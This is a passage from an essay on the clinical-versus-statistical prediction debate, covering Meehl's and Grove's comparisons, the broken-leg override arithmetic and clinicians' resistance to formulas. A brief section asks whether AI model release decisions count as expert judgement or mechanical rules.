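# Why Expert Communities Resist Mechanical Evaluation, and What This Predicts for AI Labs

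## Two ways of turning evidence into a verdict

Mechanical evaluation means reaching a verdict about a person, a patient or a product by a fixed procedure, such as a formula or a table, instead of by an expert's overall judgment of the evidence. Researchers have compared the two methods since the 1920s, mainly on predictions of human behaviour and medical outcomes, and psychologists call the dispute over the results the clinical–statistical controversy. Its central text is *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), by Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota. Simple formulas have mostly matched or beaten the experts in these comparisons, but most experts have kept relying on their own judgment. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar choice of method when they use test results and staff impressions to decide whether a new model is fit to release.

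### Expert judgement and mechanical rules

Suppose Jones applies to dental school. The dean's committee reads the file, discusses it and expects Jones to do poorly. A clerk enters the same facts into an equation, which predicts that Jones will do well. Grove and Meehl (1996) use this case in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* to answer professionals who say they use both methods and see no conflict between them. The school cannot both admit and reject Jones, so it must choose which forecast to follow. The methods can still improve each other over the years, because the committee can learn from the statistics and the equation can include a factor that the committee noticed first.

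The committee uses expert judgement, which the psychology literature calls "clinical" judgement in any field. Its members combine the evidence in their heads or in discussion, without a fixed procedure, and they may weigh a poor chemistry grade heavily in one file and lightly in the next. The clerk uses a mechanical rule, a fixed procedure that always gives the same output for the same inputs, such as a formula, table, checklist score or threshold. If the school normally follows the equation but the committee rejects Jones despite the equation's result, that departure from the rule is an override.

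An actuarial rule is a mechanical rule whose weights or probabilities come from recorded past outcomes, as an insurer's life tables do. Many mechanical rules are not actuarial. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) gives the example of a tax credit, where a hard threshold on income and expenses determines who qualifies, and nobody derived that threshold from data on what happened to earlier claimants.

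A mechanical procedure can easily be made actuarial. In a 1928 study of parole in Illinois, the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave each prisoner a 0 or a 1 on 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and work history, then mechanically added up the scores. He compared the totals with what the men had done after release. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, one offended again; of the 25 with fewer than five, 19 did. Adding these figures turns the tally into an actuarial table, which a parole board can use to estimate the risk for the next man with the same total.

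### Kind of evidence and mode of combination

Meehl distinguished the kind of evidence in a file, such as test scores or interview impressions, from the mode of combination, meaning how a person or a mechanical rule turns that evidence into a verdict. Either kind of evidence can be combined in either mode. People often miss this distinction and take the case for mechanical rules as a case for numbers over impressions, or for tests over interviews.

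| Kind of evidence | Combined by expert judgement | Combined by mechanical rule |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores and other measurements | A psychologist looks over a patient's scores on a personality questionnaire and forms a view of the diagnosis | A clerk puts the same scores into an equation that classes the patient as neurotic or psychotic |
| Impressions, interviews and life histories | A clinic team discusses a social worker's case history and decides what to expect of the patient | A clerk combines psychiatrists' ratings of a patient, with fixed weights, into a forecast of how the patient will respond to treatment |

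The bottom right-hand cell surprises people. One example is a scale that Wittman published in 1941 to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. According to Grove and Meehl, none of its 30 items was a test score. Some were fairly plain facts, such as how long the psychosis had lasted. Others were highly interpretive, such as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character in Freud's sense. The scale was still mechanical because its weights were the same for every patient. Nurses' notes can be used in the same way, since anyone can count how often the word "withdrawn" occurs in a chart and enter the count in a formula.

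A study in Meehl's 1954 book, excerpted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, compares the two ways of reaching a verdict from the same evidence. Skilled case readers rated several fairly complex factors in the records of first interviews. A crude index built from their ratings correlated 0.62 with the later outcome in the cases used to construct it, and 0.52 in 47 new ones (a correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). When the same readers predicted the outcome directly from the same interviews, their predictions had no validity and did not agree with one another. The readers could identify what mattered in an interview but could not combine it into a valid prediction. One small study is weak evidence on its own, but this one shows why it is useful to distinguish gathering evidence from combining it.

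The border between the two is not always sharp. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, ask how to classify an overall impression, such as an interviewer's sense that a candidate "feels right". It could be one more input to the formula, or a verdict the interviewer has already reached by combining many smaller observations. They advise putting it into the formula to find out whether it predicts anything.

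### What makes a comparison fair

To show that one mode works better than the other, a researcher needs a comparison that does not accidentally favour either. Meehl compared them only on questions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a student will pass or a parolee will reoffend. Recht notes that Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

In a fair test, the expert and the formula judge the same cases, including the hard ones. Experts like to reserve judgement on doubtful cases, and a clinician who answers only the easy ones will look better than a formula that has to answer them all. Grove and Meehl therefore left out comparisons in which only the clinician could abstain when they gathered the research. A fair test also applies the formula to people whose data weren't used to build it, because a formula fitted to one group will partly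 reflect chance features of that group.

Ideally the expert and the formula also work from identical information. In most studies the experts had everything the formula had plus additional information, often from an interview. Grove and Meehl accept such studies because the bias favours the expert. A win for the formula is therefore still valid evidence, but a win for the expert could be due to either better judgement or the extra information. Dawes and colleagues cite an intensive care study in which a specialist who had examined the patients predicted better than APACHE-II, a scoring system for the severity of illness. A later version of the system was better than such specialists at predicting which patients would survive to leave hospital.

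Someone must also record what happened afterwards, preferably without knowing the forecasts. In Wittman's study, the hospital's staff made the prognoses and a staff meeting later judged the results, which probably biased the judgments in the staff's favor. Forecasts that people act on are harder to check. If nurses expect a patient to turn violent and take precautions, the patient may stay calm, and a sound warning is recorded as a false alarm. A parole board never learns how the prisoners it refused would have behaved. Dawes and colleagues grant that a problem like this might explain the result of any single study, but object that critics need a new explanation for every study and offer no data for any of them. That reply is strong when there are well over a hundred studies, but it would be weak in a field with only a handful of recorded outcomes.

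The last condition is that average accuracy decides the winner, and Recht argues that this condition does most of the work. His reasoning starts by sorting people into groups whose recorded data are identical. Call the share of a group for whom the event happens *q*, and let every member receive the same forecast *p*. If S(*p*, 1) is the penalty when the event happens and S(*p*, 0) the penalty when it does not, the group's average penalty is

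*q* × S(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × S(*p*, 0).

That expression contains nothing about any individual. Once the penalty is fixed, the best forecast depends only on *q*, which is the kind of rate that actuarial tables record. Suppose seven of ten students will pass, and the penalty is the squared distance between forecast and outcome. Forecasting 1 for every student gives an average penalty of 0.30. Forecasting 0.7 for every student gives 0.21, and no other single figure gives a lower average. The choice of metric therefore determines what kind of method will win. Recht calls this "metrical determinism."

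The argument is correct, but it applies only to the best possible rule for a given set of data, which one can identify for certain only after the outcomes are known. A working formula takes its rates from past cases, so it stays accurate only while new cases resemble old ones. Recht points out that medical risk scores can stay in use for decades though they lose their accuracy within years. Many of the formulas in the early studies were also far from the best possible, with weights that somebody had simply guessed. No theorem guaranteed that those formulas would match trained professionals, so researchers had to test them to find out.

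### The broken-leg case

Even people who accept all this tend to raise one objection, which Meehl raised himself. A sociologist's equation gives Professor X a 0.84 probability of going to the cinema this Friday. The sociologist then learns that Professor X broke a leg a few days ago and is immobilised in a hip cast. The sociologist should obviously ignore the equation. Psychologists call any such situation a broken-leg case, in which a rare, decisive fact that the rule does not take into account justifies overriding it. Each such fact may be rare, but there are many different ones, and together they could affect a good share of files.

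When the outcome is yes or no, experts gain by looking for broken legs only if they are right in more than half of the cases where they override the rule. Suppose an expert and a rule agree on 80 of 100 cases, and the expert overrides the rule on the other 20. They are equally accurate on the 80, so the comparison depends on the 20, where exactly one of them is right each time. If the expert is right on 10 of those, the two tie, so the expert needs at least 11 to beat the rule.

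Suppose the expert and the rule are both right on 60 of the 80 cases where they agree. If 11 of the expert's 20 overrides are good, the expert gets 71 cases right and the rule gets 69. If only 8 are good, the expert gets 68 and the rule gets 72. The 60 doesn't affect which of them does better, because it adds equally to both scores. Grove and Meehl suggest that people misjudge the comparison because experts remember the overrides that rescued a case and forget those that spoiled one.

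By the same arithmetic, if a study finds that the experts did no better than the rule overall, they cannot have been right in more than half of the cases where they disagreed with it. Grove and Meehl conclude that most of the facts experts treat as broken legs do not justify overriding the rule. Anyone can see that a person is in a hip cast, and everyone knows how it will affect their plans for Friday. But when a parole board senses that a prisoner has changed, both the change and its link to the outcome are open to doubt.

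Grove and Meehl add that not all disagreements with the rule are deliberate. Many arise because the expert weighs the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently. Suppose 5 of the 20 overrides rest on a real exception, and the expert is right on 4 of them. The other 15 come from errors in weighing the facts, and the expert is right on 5 of those. The expert is then right on 9 of the 20 and loses to the rule overall, 69 to 71. Forbidding the 5 well-founded overrides would lower the expert's score to 66, while following the rule everywhere except in those 5 cases would score 74, better than either the expert or the rule alone. Grove and Meehl therefore advise keeping overrides but setting a high bar for them. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested the idea.

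Some evidence suggests that experts override rules too often. Dawes and colleagues report an experiment in which people guessed which of two baseball players had won an annual award, after learning that the player on the higher-placed team won 70 per cent of the time. Always picking that player would have given 14 correct answers. People averaged fewer, and those who knew baseball well did worse than those who did not, apparently because they used the rule less often.

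The psychology department at the University of Oregon had adopted a cut-off on grades and test scores for graduate applicants, and Dawes secretly tested whether it needed exceptions. He told his colleagues on the admissions committee that they would see only applicants above the cut-off, but he also included any below it who had a special strength that the numbers missed. Nobody noticed, and none of these applicants was rated highly enough to have a chance of admission, because for each of them someone above the cut-off had a comparable strength. Making exceptions would therefore not have changed whom the committee admitted, though the test did not measure how those applicants would have done as students.

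The requirement of 11 out of 20 also depends on all mistakes being equally bad. If the experts override the rule only to be more cautious, and missing a disaster is ten times as bad as a false alarm, then two good overrides in 20 outweigh the 18 bad ones. But moving the rule's cut-off can account for the same difference, and the experts would then again have to show that their overrides improve on the rule.

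### Where an AI release decision falls

When an AI company decides whether to release a model, the decision often belongs in the top left-hand cell of the table. Software runs the model on sets of problems and counts the passes, so the scoring is mechanical. People then read the scores alongside reports from colleagues who have tried the model, and decide through discussion what the evidence shows. Automating the tests does not move the decision to another column, just as a psychologist who interprets a machine-scored questionnaire is still using judgment. If a developer set in advance the score at which it would hold a model back, and kept to it, it would be using a mechanical rule. That rule would be actuarial only if the cut-off came from a record of how earlier models with similar scores had behaved after release.

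## Clinical psychology: what the comparisons found

Burgess also compared his 1928 parole tally with the forecasts of psychiatrists in the Illinois prisons. Grove and Meehl know of no earlier comparison between a formula and experts in predicting human behavior. The formula was slightly more accurate, which is roughly what most later comparisons have found when they did not end in a tie.

### The early contests

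Recht gives figures for two psychiatrists, who marked each prisoner as likely to violate parole, unlikely to violate it, or uncertain. Their predictions of success were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time, and their predictions of violation 30 and 51 per cent. Burgess's rule predicted success for anyone with at least ten favourable factors. Its predictions of success were right 86 per cent of the time and its predictions of violation 51 per cent, and it also covered the men the psychiatrists had marked as uncertain. Grove and Meehl describe the study differently, with three psychiatrists and 3,000 parolees, and credit the psychiatrists with slightly better predictions of success than the rule. In both accounts, the psychiatrists as a group did worse than the rule at identifying future violators. The rule was not good at this either, since about half of the men it marked as likely violators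 did not violate.

In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared counsellors' forecasts of college freshmen's grades with those of an equation that used only a college aptitude score and a high school record. The counsellors had both numbers, along with notes from a preliminary interview, several further tests, and an eight-page form on matters such as hobbies, siblings and whether the student had a quiet place to study. They also interviewed each student themselves. The two methods were about equally accurate for women, but the equation did significantly better for men, by 8 per cent in predicted variance, the share of the differences in grades that a forecast accounts for.

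Wittman's 1941 scale for patients with schizophrenia had a much larger margin over the psychiatrists. Grove and Meehl took these hit rates from a graph in the original paper:

| Outcome after electroshock therapy | Scale correct | Psychiatrists correct | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remission | 90% | 52% | 56 |
| Much improved | 86% | 41% | 66 |
| Improved | 75% | 36% | 51 |
| Slightly improved | 46% | 34% | 31 |
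| Unimproved | 85% | 49% | 139 |

Over all 343 patients, that comes to about 81 per cent for the scale and 45 per cent for the psychiatrists. Grove and Meehl think the outcome ratings were probably biased in the psychiatrists' favour. But this is one study with an unusually large gap, so we should not expect a similar gap elsewhere.

### Counting the studies

By 1954 Meehl could find about 20 such comparisons. *Paul Meehl*, a profile by the Association for Psychological Science, gives his count as 11 wins for statistics, 8 ties and 1 win for the clinicians. His count in 1965 was 33, 17 and 1. Neither of the clinicians' wins held up. The 1954 win rested on inflated test statistics, and Grove and Meehl say Meehl should have scored it as a tie. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg disputed the 1965 win in 1968.

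A count of wins doesn't show how large the margins were, so Grove and his colleagues did a meta-analysis, a pooled statistical analysis of existing studies. They searched for studies published in English since the 1920s that compared human and mechanical forecasts of behaviour or health, and found 136, containing 617 comparisons. They took the median difference in accuracy within each study and converted it to a common scale. They counted a study as a win only if the difference reached 0.1 on that scale, about the gap between 50 and 60 per cent correct, or between correlations of 0.50 and 0.57.

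In Grove and Meehl's 1996 summary, 64 studies favoured the rule by that standard, 64 were roughly equal and 8 favoured the clinician. Recht gives percentages from the full 2000 report of 46, 48 and just under 6, which correspond to 63, 65 and 8 studies, so one study seems to have moved from a win for the rule to a tie. Recht also puts the margin for a win at about five percentage points, but the margin in Grove and Meehl's worked example is ten points.

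The rule did better than the clinician in 64 of the 136 studies, the clinician did better in 8, and the two tied in the other 64, so the overall result depends on how you count ties. Grove and Meehl argue that ties should go to the rule because it usually costs less. That is a reasonable argument about cost, but it doesn't show that the rule is more accurate, and it assumes that somebody has already built and checked a formula for the task.

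The eight studies in which clinicians beat the rule had nothing obvious in common, although Grove had hoped to find fields in which clinicians excelled. He and Meehl attributed these results to chance and to the extra information that clinicians often had. Experience and professional training made little or no difference to how well clinicians did against the rule.

In 2006 Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues published a second meta-analysis, limited to predictions by mental health practitioners. Recht cites 48 comparisons from it. Statistics did better in 52 per cent of them, the clinician did better in 10 per cent, and the two were about equal in 38 per cent. *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, a Palo Alto University overview for forensic psychologists, puts the average advantage of statistics in this meta-analysis at 13 per cent,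 rising to 17 per cent for violent or criminal behaviour, compared with an average of about 10 per cent in Grove's.

### A modest advantage, and some newer evidence

An advantage of that size matters to a parole board that decides thousands of cases, though a psychologist who sees a few dozen patients a year might never notice it. It is also an advantage over weak predictions. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of parole in Pennsylvania, where the board followed its interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. About a quarter of the parolees failed within a year. None of the interviewers' ratings predicted any of the outcomes, and the highest correlation was 0.06. A formula that used the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22. The formula was clearly better, but it accounted for only about 5 per cent of the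 variation in outcomes.

Much of the older evidence on offenders is also poor. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined the reviews that had concluded that structured methods were superior, and found that none had directly compared risk assessment tools with unstructured judgement. Two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89 per cent had serious flaws. Many used a legal or administrative decision instead of measuring anyone's judgement.

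The group then made the missing comparison in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 31 studies that tested both methods directly, with 45,673 judgements of risk. They had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis for the answer it gives. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgement did, and the result held after a correction for the weaker studies. This agrees with the older reviews and is better evidence than they offered.

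Results from medicine are less favourable to formulas. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, a systematic review of 41 studies, compared doctors with formulas that forecast the course of an illness. The usual measure is the chance that a forecast ranks a patient who will have the outcome above one who will not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The medians were close, at 0.73 for the formulas and 0.71 for the doctors. The reviewers rated 39 of the 41 studies as having a high risk of bias, so the evidence is weak, but it does not support the idea that any formula will beat any doctor.

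In structured professional judgement, a forensic psychology method from the 1990s, an assessor rates a fixed list of risk factors and then decides on the overall risk without a formula. According to Palo Alto University, the method predicts about as well as actuarial tools do. This complicates Meehl's argument, which would lead one to expect worse forecasts because the final step is expert judgement. An analysis of 73 samples with 24,827 people also found that the type of tool made no significant difference. Of the people whom the violence tools classed as high-risk, 41 per cent went on to commit a violent offence, compared with 9 per cent of those classed as low-risk.

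That comparison uses different samples, so it is weaker than a test of both methods on the same people. Studies by a tool's own designers also report results about twice as good as those of independent studies. But if the finding is right, much of the benefit may come from making every assessor consider the same relevant facts, and less from preventing them from making the final judgment.

### Why rules win

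Part of the answer is that people are inconsistent. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, measured this effect with data that Meehl had collected. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had judged how psychotic each of 861 psychiatric patients was, using only 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. Goldberg compared their judgements with each patient's existing diagnosis, either neurosis or psychosis. He also fitted an equation to each psychologist's judgements, rather than to the diagnoses. The equation therefore captured only the weights that the psychologist seemed to give the 11 scores and contained no information about who was really psychotic.

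For 26 of the 29 psychologists, the equation Goldberg had derived from their judgements predicted the diagnoses better than they did. The typical psychologist's judgements correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical equation's predictions correlated 0.31. Goldberg's explanation is that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, tiredness or a quarrel at home may lead a psychologist to judge the same profile differently on different days, while the equation applies the psychologist's usual weights every time.

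The accuracy of the two can be written as

model = *G* × *R*ₑ

psychologist = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *N*.

*G* is the agreement between the psychologist's weighted forecasts and those of the best linear formula, and *R*ₑ is how well that formula predicts the diagnosis. *R*ₛ is how closely the psychologist sticks to their own weights, and *N* is what the psychologist gains by departing from them for good reasons. The averages in Goldberg's data were 0.68 for *G*, 0.46 for *R*ₑ and 0.77 for *R*ₛ. The model therefore scores 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist's inconsistency lowers this to 0.31 × 0.77, or 0.24, and good departures from the weights add back a little over 0.04. So the psychologists saw something in the profiles that a weighted sum misses, but they lost more through inconsistency than they gained from it.

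Goldberg also found that averaging the judgements of all 29 psychologists improved accuracy. Their mean judgement correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.33 for a model of that mean. One person's erratic judgements tend to cancel another's, so there is little inconsistency left for a model to remove. However, few clinics can ask 29 psychologists about every patient, and even this panel did much worse than an actuarial formula that added three of the scores and subtracted two others, whose correlation was 0.44. Inconsistency therefore explains only a small part of the gap between 0.28 and 0.44, most of which came from psychologists giving the scores the wrong weights.

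The formula's weights were crude, since every score counted as plus one or minus one. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that such weights are often good enough. Dawes used data on 111 graduate students in psychology at Oregon, whom the faculty had rated from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). The predictors were Graduate Record Examination (GRE) score, undergraduate grade average and the selectivity of the student's college. Weights fitted by regression gave a correlation of 0.38 with the faculty ratings when tested on students outside the fitting sample. Equal weights gave 0.48, and the admissions committee's own ratings gave 0.19.

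The last figure deserves less trust than it usually gets. It comes from only 23 students, because the committee kept changing its rating scale. With a group that small, a correlation of 0.19 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.6. The committee had also admitted all of these students, so its ratings covered a narrow range, which tends to lower a correlation. The comparison between equal and fitted weights uses far more students and is more informative.

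An example adapted from Dawes helps explain why equal weights do well. One applicant has a GRE score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7. Serious applicants range from about 500 to 800 on the test and from 3.0 to 4.0 in grades. Scoring each result from 0 to 100 by its place in that range gives the first applicant 83 for the test and 30 for grades, a total of 113. The second gets 60 and 70, a total of 130, and ranks higher. If the test counts double, the first applicant leads by 197 to 190. A committee member who gives more weight to test scores in one file and to grades in the next could rank these two either way.

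A third applicant with 620 and 3.2 would get 40 and 20. This applicant is behind the other two on both measures and so comes last whatever the weights, provided neither is negative. Strong students tend to have both better scores and better grades, so many comparisons are like this, and the exact weights matter only in the close ones. Fitted weights also reflect chance patterns in the sample. Dawes says regression needs 15 or 20 cases for each predictor before it does better than equal weights on new cases.

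Dawes argues that experts are good at choosing what to look for and at coding it, but bad at combining the information. He cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The doctors rated several features of each biopsy and then the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their ratings of the separate features did predict survival time. The formula depended on the doctors, who had decided which features mattered and examined the slides.

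Goldberg's result has one well-known exception. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to pick out the 30 of 60 firms that would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74 per cent of the time, and models of their judgments were right 72 per cent of the time. Goldberg reanalysed the data after adjusting some badly skewed financial ratios, and then 72 per cent of the models did better than the officers they were based on. Dawes treats the matter as settled in the models' favour, but the reanalysis also shows that someone has to prepare the inputs properly before a simple formula will work. Dawes and colleagues report that a formula fitted to actual bankruptcies was right 82 per cent of the time.

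Later researchers proposed *fast and frugal heuristics*, short rules that use only a few facts, as descriptions of how people really decide. *From Meehl to Fast and Frugal Heuristics (and Back)* reports that these heuristics are often more accurate than the actuarial models that Meehl recommended. This finding is a good reason to doubt elaborate formulas, but it does not vindicate human judgement. A heuristic that a researcher writes down and applies identically to every case is itself a mechanical rule, and a person working without a rule may not apply it reliably.

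### The critics

The psychologist Robert Holt, among the most persistent critics of this research, criticised details of several studies in 1970 and suggested that prediction may not be very important in clinical work compared with understanding the patient. Dawes replied that understanding ought to bring at least some ability to predict. Both points seem right. The comparisons do not cover work such as finding out why a patient keeps losing jobs, where the therapist is not choosing from a short list of outcomes. But clinicians also advise on parole, suicide risk and who should get which treatment, and in those cases a claim to understand the patient implies a forecast that someone can check.

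Drew Westen and Joel Weinberger accept much of the case for statistical combination but object to what people infer from it. They argue that clinicians are skilled observers whose observations can be valid data if researchers give them a proper instrument for recording what they see. Westen later worked with DeFife, Drill and colleagues on a study that compared therapists' reports of their patients' functioning and life histories, including employment and childhood abuse, with the patients' own reports. The reports correlated between 0.40 and 0.66, and where they differed, the therapists tended to be cautious. This counts against using Meehl's findings as a reason to ignore what clinicians notice, though not against the findings themselves, since the therapists were not making forecasts.

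Recht quotes an older form of his objection that scoring by averages settles the contest in advance. The psychologist Gordon Allport wrote in 1942 that if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from such a home has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, because he will either offend again or not. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill rightly told doctors who argued this way that if every patient were truly unique, their past patients would be no guide either, and clinical experience would be as useless as statistics.

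Hill defends using averages to make forecasts, but Recht also worries about what the averages leave out. A doctor or trial judge often considers benefits that no one has entered in the data, and the patient or defendant cares about their own case rather than the hit rate. Changing the penalties for different mistakes can fix some of this, but only for harms that someone has thought to record. Meehl's result still holds for the question he asked, which was which method forecasts a recorded outcome more accurately. Further comparisons would not show whether that outcome is the right one to care about.

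Recht adds that heavy use of rules has drawbacks, because practitioners who defer to an app all day may lose their skill or stop paying attention. Studies that compare hit rates on a fixed set of cases would not detect these effects, because the experts in them trained without the rule. They matter most when a formula goes out of date, since a clinic then needs people who can tell that the formula's forecasts have become wrong.

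## Clinical psychology: what sustained the resistance

Few clinical psychologists have used formulas enough to lose their skill that way. For *Survey on the Use of Clinical and Mechanical Prediction Methods*, Vrieze and Grove (2009) wrote to 491 members of the American Psychological Association's clinical division, and 183 (37 per cent) replied. Of these, 98 per cent made predictions by expert judgement and 31 per cent used mechanical rules. Vrieze and Grove knew of no earlier figures. Psychologists interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply, so the share of the whole division using mechanical rules may have been lower.

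The most common reason for not using mechanical prediction was the belief that it is conceptually misguided. Many non-users therefore objected to the method itself, not just to its cost or the trouble of finding a formula.

A later survey, *Clinicians' Practices and Attitudes Toward Depression Assessment*, covered 585 clinicians, mostly in Britain, the United States, Sweden and the Netherlands. Eighty per cent mainly combined their data by judgement, and 11 per cent mainly did so statistically. The 11 per cent doesn't show a fall from the earlier 31 per cent, because it counts only clinicians whose main method was statistical. Most clinicians accepted numbers as evidence even though they combined them by judgement. Eighty-three per cent used rating scales, and 77 per cent agreed that standardised, valid and reliable assessment is important.

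### The arguments clinicians gave

Grove and Meehl listed 17 objections they had often heard, and answered each one. They worded the objections themselves, so a clinician might have put some of them better.

The case of Jones and the dental school was their answer to "we use both methods". One compromise is to show clinicians the formula's result before they decide. *Clinstix*, a set of teaching notes (Vrieze, 2016), reports that judges who saw the result of Goldberg's five-score formula still did worse than the formula. Another compromise is to have the clinician make a forecast first and then enter it in the formula with a fixed weight. *Holistic and Mechanical Combination in Psychological Assessment* (Neumann, Niessen and colleagues, 2022) counts this as a mechanical rule but says that nobody yet knows whether it predicts better than letting the clinician adjust the formula's answer. This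 second compromise is a sensible way to use both methods, though the clinician no longer makes the final decision.

Many clinicians also shared Allport's objection and said that their own patient was unique. When students said this, Meehl told them about a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and goes free if he survives (*Why I Do Not Attend Case Conferences*, 1973). The prisoner can use a revolver with live rounds in five of its six chambers or one with a single live round. Meehl never met anyone who would be equally willing to use the gun with five rounds. Although the prisoner chooses only once, he should still choose by the frequencies, because his chance of surviving is five in six with the single-round gun and one in six with the other.

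Uniqueness does make it hard to decide which group to take the frequency from. Grove and Meehl use Meehl, then aged 75, as the example. An actuary could start from the death rate for white men of his age. Taking account of his damaged heart valve raises the rate, and taking account of his daily five-mile walk lowers it. Each rate is correct for its own group. One standard answer is to pick the narrowest group that still has enough cases for a stable rate, but groups shrink quickly. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 groups, so even Burgess's 3,000 parolees would average fewer than three to a group. Statisticians have no exact rule for how narrow the group should be. A clinician who thinks back to "similar" patients has the same problem, usually with fewer cases.

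Other clinicians said that the studies did not apply to them personally. Grove and Meehl ask the reader to imagine 20 studies of five clinicians each, in which one or two of the 100 clinicians beat the formula. A clinician who claims to be an exception is claiming to be in the top one or two per cent. Even the clinicians who beat the formula may just have been lucky, since nobody retested them on new cases. A clinician who had recorded forecasts and outcomes for years and could show the results would have a good objection.

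Another objection was that clinicians want to change what a patient does, not just predict it. Choosing a treatment also involves a forecast, but the formula must forecast how the patient would do under each treatment. A table might show that 60 per cent of patients with a certain history relapse, without showing how many would have relapsed under another treatment. Finding that out requires comparing outcomes under each treatment. Burgess's parole tally and Sarbin's grade equation included no such comparison, so they could help a board or a college select people but not decide how to help them.

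Finally, some clinicians found the method dehumanising. Grove and Meehl reply that how a doctor reaches a decision is separate from how the doctor treats the patient. A doctor who prescribes penicillin because studies show that it works better can still be kind to the person with the sore throat. They add that a clinician who picks the less accurate method because it feels warmer is using the patient for the clinician's own comfort. This answers the charge of coldness, but it is a weaker answer to a patient who wants a person to decide and would accept a few more mistakes in return, because Grove and Meehl assume that the more accurate forecast is better for the patient.

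They grant that a few of the 17 objections are plausible, including the broken-leg case, the choice of group and the worry that a formula's weights may not suit another clinic. They call most of the others confused or tendentious, often because the objector holds the formula to a stricter standard than the clinician. For example, critics complain that a formula goes out of date as the world changes, but a clinician's experience also comes from the past.

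Meehl's critic Holt conceded the main point in 1986, writing that it was "not only foolish but at times unethical" for clinicians to still believe they could predict anything better than a suitably programmed computer. Even so, most of the psychologists in Vrieze and Grove's 2009 survey did not use mechanical prediction rules.

### How much of the non-use was reasonable

Clinicians also objected that they had no formula for their clinic. In 1955 this was often true. That year Meehl's presidential address to the Midwestern Psychological Association, *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, called for a manual in which a clinician could look up a patient's test profile and read off what is usually true of people who have it. By 1973 he could refer to several such systems for the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, and by 1996 clinics could buy an automated report on the test for about $30 a patient,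 though such reports were not necessarily actuarial.

Grove and Meehl argued that a clinic with no formula could borrow one or build one. A formula that did 20 per cent better than clinicians in several other places might lose half of that advantage in a new clinic and still be ahead. To build its own, a clinic could have a trainee or a clerk tally forecasts and outcomes for a few hundred cases. Meehl once calculated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. Dawes (2005), in *The ethical implications of Paul Meehl's work*, adds that people can develop nearly optimal rules even for new situations, which fits his earlier finding that equal weights often do well.

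This advice works when the outcome is common and soon known, such as whether a patient drops out of therapy, but it works much less well for suicide. If one patient in 100 dies by suicide within the period that matters, 300 cases will include about three deaths, too few to show which facts predict them. Weighting the facts equally doesn't solve this problem, because someone still has to know which facts to include.

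Many of the tests on offer were also poor. Meehl illustrated this with an invented test for telling schizophrenia from anxiety neurosis, tried on 100 patients with each. The difference between the groups is statistically significant at the 0.01 level, which he thought typical of published studies. With groups of that size, the averages need to differ by only 0.37 of a standard deviation to reach that level. If the two conditions are equally common, the best cut-off lies halfway between the averages, about 0.18 of a standard deviation from each, and it classifies 57 per cent of patients correctly, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Psychologists lost very little by ignoring tests this weak, and Meehl thought that a considerable number of those then urged on clinicians, perhaps most, were close to worthless.

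For many decisions in the 1950s, then, it was reasonable for a clinician to use no formula. The failure to record outcomes in the decades that followed is harder to defend, because nobody could build the missing formulas without those records. The shortage of formulas also doesn't explain why so many psychologists in 2009 thought the whole approach was misguided, since that objection applies to good formulas as well as bad ones.

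### The causes proposed for the rest

Grove and Meehl suggested several social and psychological causes for the remaining resistance. They were advocates for one side of the dispute, and nearly every cause they listed is a failing or fear of their opponents. Later research is not fully independent of their list. Grove co-wrote the 2009 survey, and Neumann and colleagues asked people who make hiring decisions to pick their reasons from a prepared list that drew partly on Grove and Meehl's article. Respondents could also add their own reasons.

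**Fear of losing work.** Grove and Meehl imagine 20 social workers who write reports for judges and learn that two of them, supervised by a statistician, could do the job as well as all 20. Meehl's estimate of what case conferences cost suggests that an administrator might well be tempted to make such a cut. But Grove and Meehl offer no evidence that this fear influenced anyone. They also note that academics who train clinicians shared the majority view, though they were unlikely to lose their jobs to a formula. Therapists, too, spend much of their time on therapy, which a prediction formula could not do. The fear may have mattered to people who mainly wrote forecasts, but it does not explain the whole profession's resistance well.

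**Professional self-image.** The partners in a law firm might be unhappy to learn that paralegals could predict an appeal court's rulings as well as they could, even if their jobs were safe. Neumann and colleagues have related survey data, though from hiring rather than clinics. In their first survey, 86 of the 93 mostly German respondents did not always use a rule. Only 5 per cent of those 86 said that a rule would make them seem less competent, and 3 per cent that it would lower their professional status. In the second survey, of 230 mostly American respondents recruited online, 23 per cent mentioned status and 23 per cent autonomy.

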